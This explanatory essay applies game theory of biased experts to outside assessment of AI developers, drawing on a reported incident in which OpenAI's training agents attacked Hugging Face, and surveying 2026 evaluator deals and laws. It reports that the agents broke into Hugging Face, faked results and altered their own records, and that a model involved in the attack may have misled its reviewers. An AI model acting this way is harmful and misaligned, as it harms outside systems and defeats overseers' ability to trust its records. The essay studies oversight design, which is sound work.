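OpenAI set the dates that the outside investigators could examine, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. OpenAI had requested the one about whether the design of ExploitGym had contributed to the behaviour. METR had earlier proposed that such investigations also ask whether an incident was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents might have done something worse, and how training had produced the behaviour, but the agreement left out all three. OpenAI wrote about training in its own report, so the public has only the developer's account of it.

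The investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could not run the main model. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts that it had selected, and later about 200 more. They also had a copy of the message board, which let them measure how much was missing from the transcripts. They took 100 messages at random, of which 15 concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and looked for the agents that had written those 15. They found only three. OpenAI repeated the exercise with about 300 messages and could trace only a quarter of them. It then supplied a much larger set of transcripts, chosen by a simple text search. With this set, the investigators traced 93 out of 100 messages to the exact action that produced each one.

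A decision-maker who sees only the documents an expert has selected usually can't tell how many the expert has withheld. Here, the message board served as a rough index to the missing transcripts. But OpenAI had to supply the message board too, and the investigators could not search its systems themselves.

The order of writing also favoured OpenAI. The investigators sent it six successive drafts before either report came out, but they did not see OpenAI's report before publication. OpenAI (2026) had said in July that the outside assessment would inform its own report. Although the reports appeared on the same day, OpenAI spoke last in the theory's terms. In Krishna and Morgan's examples with unequal biases, the decision-maker does better if the less biased expert speaks last.

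Readers disagreed about how independent the investigation was. One critic, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, argued that nobody could call it independent in any sense, because OpenAI could redact the text and refuse access next time. This goes too far, since the investigators contradicted OpenAI about the motive, found the faked results and published their own conflict of interest. OpenAI also gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. The critic is more convincing about access, because redaction affects what investigators can say about the evidence, while the limits on dates and questions affect what evidence they look for.

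Another commenter complained that OpenAI had allowed study of only 7 to 13 July. The short summary in Greenblatt's (2026) *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* gives the same dates. But the full report gives the permitted period as 26 June to 13 July and says that nearly all the transcripts came from the last week. An author's summary can differ from his own report without any intent to mislead.

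### Which of the theory's assumptions hold

Hugging Face's logs, the message board and the transcripts contain overlapping information about the attack, so they can be checked against each other. This isn't possible for the training runs, the missed alerts or the safeguards in OpenAI's products, because the information about them is divided.

The parties' knowledge is also imperfect and changes over time. Dubach points out in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that OpenAI updated its account during the summer, and argues that dated corrections are not evidence of a failure in reporting. A rule that punished every inconsistency would discourage such corrections.

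Even where the two reports agree, both may be wrong for the same reason. Both found little sign that the agents had tried to deceive people, as opposed to automated checks. But the investigators had far more text than they could read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, a model that had taken part in the attack, to read it. They noticed that it often adopted the point of view of the agents it was reviewing, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

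Most of the models assume that the decision-maker knows each expert's bias, but with developers she often has only a rough idea. This matters when a developer withholds information. OpenAI, for example, removed details about how it had trained the main model and limited the investigators to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, citing intellectual property. A company would withhold such information whether it was hiding a danger or protecting a valuable secret, so she can't assume the worst whenever a developer is silent, and the unravelling argument fails. The investigators reduced the problem by stating that, apart from the redactions they had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions. The Straits Times reports that in a separate review of OpenAI's monitoring system that summer, METR and Redwood could not independently disclose the redactions.

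Some of the disagreement is about probabilities. OpenAI calls the incident an outlier that required a rare combination of events. Bonta's count of 80 incidents and METR's count of dozens suggest a pattern, though they may define an incident differently. On LessWrong, one reader asked whether monitoring agents' written reasoning would stop being a sensible safeguard within a year, and another thought this was too strong. Nothing suggests the two readers wanted different outcomes. Better records of how often incidents happen should narrow disagreements like these.

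Safety decisions have several dimensions, including what a system can do, how well its safeguards work, what benefits it brings and what would be lost by delay. This should help, since Battaglini's construction relies on experts who are biased about different things. A developer and a critic may both want to know which safeguards work, even if they disagree about delay. But if they disagree mainly about delay, they have opposite biases on the same question, and the construction fails. The dimensions are also linked. When AI agents break into a well-defended company, they show both that they are highly skilled and that containment failed, so a developer can't report one without affecting what people believe about the other. And if a licensing body can only say yes or no, each expert will slant whichever answers help get the ruling he wants. Separate advice is more useful to a legislature that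 can set testing requirements, delays and penalties separately.

Those with access to the evidence can verify much of it. The outside investigators could test claims against transcripts, which makes the case closer to a persuasion game than to cheap talk. But the theory of verifiable evidence assumes that nobody can forge it. OpenAI assured the investigators that the transcripts were unredacted, and the investigators saw no sign of redaction. The agents themselves had altered some of the records. The investigators looked for subtler alterations and found none, but they note that the most successful tampering might leave no trace in a transcript.

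## Procedures for pooling assessments of AI systems

A legislature or licensing body can change what information an AI developer and its critics each have, what it asks them, who speaks last and who pays the auditor, even though it can't change what they want.

Access to the training records matters most, because most of the other procedures depend on it. While only the developer holds the records, a critic can object but can't prove anything. If the decision-maker gives the same records to the critic and an outside auditor, she has three informed parties and can follow the median of their answers, as long as they don't coordinate. An auditor who hopes for another contract may agree with the developer to report the same low figure, which would then be the median.

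Shared access also lets each side correct the other with proof, as in the result of Milgrom and Roberts. If there are too many records to read, the auditor should open a random sample so that the developer can't choose which ones are read. All this assumes that the records are genuine and that the developer can disclose them without much risk in court.

Some records will stay secret whatever she does. When a question depends on them, she can split it, as in Battaglini's construction, and ask each party only about the parts where it has little to gain by distorting the answer. For example, she can ask the developer which of two safeguards is weaker, provided that the answer only moves effort from one to the other and doesn't delay the release. The laboratory results suggest that she should also stop each party from commenting on the other's question.

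Fines for false statements can partly make up for missing access, but only if somebody eventually finds out the truth. The fines should rise with the size of the lie and apply only to statements the speaker knew were false, so they don't discourage honest corrections.

### Why averaging the two sides fails

Suppose θ is how strict the conditions for releasing a system should be, from 0 (no conditions) to 1 (the strictest possible). The developer has a bias of −0.3 and the critic a bias of +0.3. Asking both for a figure and taking the average may not recover θ, even though their biases are equal and opposite.

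If both experts know that she will average their figures, then in state 0.5 the critic wants an average of 0.8 and the developer wants 0.2. Each shifts his figure to offset the other's, until the critic says 1 and the developer says 0. The same happens in every state between 0.2 and 0.8, so the average is always ½ in that range and doesn't help her distinguish these states. Outside that range, the average moves with the state but is wrong by 0.3. In state 1, for example, the critic says 1, the developer says 0.4, and she chooses 0.7. Her expected loss is 0.054, compared with 0.083 if she heard nothing. She also has no reason to stick to the average, because if she understood the two strategies, she would choose 1 after hearing 1 and 0.4.

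Averaging suits honest people whose errors are independent. When interests are opposed, it needs something to deter the parties from reporting the ends of the scale. Suppose each party also loses k times the square of his own exaggeration. Each then exaggerates by 0.3/(2k), in opposite directions, and the average is exactly right as long as both reports stay on the scale. (Sanesi and Vaccari's rule of adding two opposed reports works in a similar way.) But this depends on the two sides being symmetric. If k is 1 for the critic and ½ for the developer, the average is about 0.04 too low. In cheap talk, where k is zero, the theory doesn't support averaging.

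### Who should speak last about a release

The decision maker does better if she hears the two parties in turn and applies Krishna and Morgan's self-serving test. Under this test, she ignores the second speaker's advice if he would gain from her following it, assuming the first speaker told the truth. The table breaks down her expected loss by how strict the conditions ought to be.

| | Critic speaks last | Developer speaks last |
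|---|---|---|
| States she learns exactly | Below 0.4 | Above 0.6 |
| Her decision in all other states | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Loss from states below 0.4 | 0 | 0.0093 |
| Loss from states between 0.4 and 0.6 | 0.0087 | 0.0087 |
| Loss from states above 0.6 | 0.0093 | 0 |
| Total | 0.018 | 0.018 |

The totals are equal, but the mistakes affect different systems. If the critic speaks last, a system that needs the strictest conditions gets only 0.7, whereas the decision-maker gets the most dangerous systems exactly right if the developer speaks last. A decision-maker who worries most about those systems should therefore let the developer speak last, even though letting the critic do so seems more cautious.

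This is because a critic with this bias would dispute even a truthful report about a very dangerous system, since he always prefers something stricter. The developer is more useful there because he can punish an exaggeration. If the critic says 0.9 about a system that needs 0.8, the developer can answer 0.3, which passes the test and leaves the critic far worse off than if he had told the truth. However, a system that needs 0.59 also gets 0.3, so she may not want this order if she thinks that moderately dangerous systems are common and that lax conditions would also do a lot of harm in those cases.

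A round of rebuttal doesn't let the decision maker learn every state, because the sizes of the two biases add up to 0.6, which is above the limit of 0.5. If the developer's bias were −0.2, the sizes would add up to exactly 0.5 and she could learn every state. The developer would first say whether the state was above 0.4. If it wasn't, the developer would name the state and the critic would reply. If it was, the critic would name it and the developer would reply. For example, if the state were 0.7 and the critic said 0.8, the developer would reply 0.4, so the critic would do better to say 0.7.

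Regulators should not apply these formulas directly, because nobody can measure whether a company's bias is −0.3 or −0.4, and the difference matters. Suppose the developer speaks last and his bias is really −0.4, but the regulator and the critic both believe it is −0.3. The critic truthfully says 0.7. The developer answers 0.1, which the test accepts, so the regulator sets conditions that are far too lax. She would have done better to ignore them both and choose ½. Laboratory subjects also rarely drew the kind of inference the test requires.

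The model is more useful for raising the question of whether the last speaker would dispute an honest answer in the cases that matter most. This question matters less when both sides can prove what they say, because the opposed experts then reveal the truth whichever speaks first.

### Paying auditors from a neutral source

The evidence about who should pay the auditor is much better. In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to hire an outside auditor every year to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested a different system in a two-year experiment with 473 plants.

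In the experiment, 233 of the plants, chosen at random, were given randomly assigned auditors who were paid a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated a random sample of the auditors' readings, and in the second year these auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate. The remaining plants kept hiring their own auditors.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, but the repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to pass a plant that was over the limit. The plants responded by cutting their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation.

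Duflo and colleagues changed the pay, the assignment and the checking together, so the results can't show clearly which change had the most effect. AI systems are also harder to audit than chimneys. A second engineer can measure the same chimney a few weeks later, but checking an opinion about whether a model might evade its monitors would take a second team with the same access. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes the field as a handful of small groups, mostly non-profits. The 80% figure may well not apply to AI, but the reason for the false reports probably does, since an AI auditor can also lose a client by finding fault.

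### When the two sides believe different things

These procedures are designed to stop people from distorting what they know, but some disagreements about AI don't come from distortion. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, the Forecasting Research Institute (2024) brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 who were sceptical. The worried group were all specialists, and the sceptics were mostly "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. The worried group's median estimate of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 was 20%, and the sceptics' was 0.12%.

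The worried group and the sceptics spent weeks discussing the question and looking for nearer-term events that would change their minds, but neither group moved much towards the other. One of the best questions they found was whether METR or a similar body would find before 2030 that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. The institute estimated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 20-point gap between the groups by about one percentage point. The groups were closer on the broader question of whether AI would do severe harm to humanity within a thousand years, including extinction or very low wellbeing. The worried group put the probability at 40% and the sceptics at 30%.

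Nobody in this study was trying to influence a decision, so the participants had much less reason to exaggerate than a developer or a campaigner has. A decision-maker therefore can't treat disagreement that persists after a long, open debate as proof that somebody is lying. She can use outside assessments to learn what a system did and whether a safeguard worked, but they may do little to narrow a disagreement about the rest of the century.

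Waiting for events may not narrow the disagreement quickly either. In a 2025 follow-up to an earlier tournament, the institute found that both superforecasters and specialists had underestimated progress in AI. Superforecasters had given a 2.3% chance, and specialists an 8.6% chance, that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which then happened. But the more accurate near-term forecasters did not hold noticeably different views about long-run risk from the less accurate ones.

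### The arrangements in December 2026

In September 2026, the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Several laws and a White House accord also deal with outside assessment. They differ most in who controls the assessor.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the assessor | Who pays | Who supplies the information | Who may reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
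| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR's donors | Anthropic, with roughly the access its own risk team has | METR can publicly dispute redactions |
| OpenAI's four assessors | OpenAI | METR takes no fee; terms for the others are less clear | OpenAI, within an agreed scope | Apollo can explain how redactions and refusals affect its findings |
| White House accord | Each company | Left open | The company | Left open; reports go to a committee of the board |
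| Illinois SB 315 | The developer | The developer, whatever the result | The developer, which must provide what the audit reasonably needs | The developer publishes a summary |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | The state approves or registers assessors; developers volunteer | No payer named in the bill's summary | The developer, if it takes part | Approved bodies report to the state every year |
| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The Commission | The developer, which risks a fine | The developer can respond before a fine |

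Anthropic's arrangement with METR gives the widest access of the voluntary schemes. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have desks, company hardware and access to internal systems, though not to customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR can question in public without revealing what was redacted. Anthropic's other evaluators have less freedom, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need approval to publish.

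METR accepts no payment for assessing risk, though developers give it access and free use of their models. Its review of part of Anthropic's February risk report shows that an assessor can disagree with the developer that gave it access. METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

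The consulting firm Accenture, another of Anthropic's evaluators, has an arrangement closer to the old system in Gujarat. Anthropic will pay for its work directly, and the two companies already run a joint business group, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports. The Gujarat results support an open letter from a group of evaluators, which argues that embedded assessors shouldn't have other significant business with the company they assess.

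In November, OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo examines whether models covertly work against their developer, METR looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce reviews OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire studies what happens inside the models, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro. Dividing the work this way uses each group's skills but leaves little overlap, so a reader can seldom check one assessor's findings against another's. OpenAI could fix this cheaply by having a second group repeat a random part of each assessment, as the engineers did in Gujarat.

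Apollo's terms make it harder to hide a refusal. Under the terms quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. But if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Readers can then treat the refusal as a warning, though OpenAI may only be protecting a trade secret. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold data merely because they are unfavourable, but an assessor who never sees the data can't easily check that promise.

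The voluntary White House accord commits six companies to work with an independent auditor or evaluator. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that it sets up no government-appointed auditor and no common method of testing. Under the wording quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the auditor's reports go to an independent committee of the company's own board, which must ensure that any problems are fixed. The reports may help the company manage its risks, but they don't inform an outside decision-maker unless somebody publishes them.

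From 2028, Illinois will require large developers of the most advanced systems to undergo an annual audit. The developer hires the auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other and the fee can't depend on the result, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. This rules out a bonus for a clean report, but a developer can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year, which was the problem in Gujarat. Wilson Sonsini notes that the developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of published documents. The developer has to publish only a "high-level summary", within 30 days of receiving the audit report, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

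The Illinois law also creates a source of information that the developer doesn't choose. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers must run an anonymous reporting channel for employees, who can also use the attorney general's hotline. An employee who has seen the same records as management can contradict management's account, so cross-checking is possible even when no critic has access to those records.

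California has put more effort into deciding who counts as independent. Under SB 813, a state agency must take steps by 2028 to select and regulate verification organisations with expertise in AI risk. AB 1405 creates a register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence and integrity, according to CIO Dive. But the SB 813 scheme is voluntary, according to *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from the Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney.

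According to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an earlier draft would have had courts presume, unless shown otherwise, that the developer of a certified system had taken reasonable care. This presumption would have drawn in more developers, but it would also have given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. Without it, the scheme avoids that danger but gives a developer with something to hide little reason to volunteer.

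The EU's AI Act comes closest to what the theory recommends on choice and pay. The Commission can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose AI model, and can appoint independent experts to evaluate the model, with access to its source code if necessary. Since August 2026 it has been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for refusing a request or giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The developer can respond before the Commission imposes a fine. Fines make lying costly, but they deter only lies that the Commission might discover, so it needs people who know what to ask for. Employees or embedded assessors may know this better than officials do.

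### Objections from developers and critics

Developers object most strongly to the loss of secrets. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared leaks. The fear is reasonable, since an assessor may also work for a competitor. Anthropic withholds the design of its models from METR for this reason, and METR keeps the embedded team's work from its other staff, as Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* describes. But a developer who alone decides which details to remove can hide a danger by calling it a trade secret. Having a neutral person read the removed passages and say whether they matter would solve most of this problem, though the developer would have to trust one more outsider.

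Another objection is that the science is too weak to support a ruling. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR (*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, 2026) that it is very difficult to make sure test results are informative outside the specific settings of the test. This is a good argument against treating any assessment as a certificate of safety, but not for relying on the developer's own tests instead, since they have the same weakness.

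Critics of OpenAI's scheme mostly complain about access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that the assessors' access is very narrow, that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors, and that they can ask to speak to staff who aren't on the approved list.

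Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that OpenAI often approves the individual members of the assessors' teams. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has a stake too, but anyone can check this claim against the published terms. The critics are right that these terms fall short of the promise. An employee doesn't need permission to ask a colleague what went wrong, and casual conversations tend to reveal the problems that nobody thought to put in the scope.

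The dispute over OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers makes employees less likely to talk to outside assessors. The company said that the researchers had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them said publicly that they believed they were dismissed because of how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. An outsider can't tell which account is right. In either case, employees who think they could lose their jobs for talking to an assessor will say less, and the assessor will depend more on what the company chooses to show.
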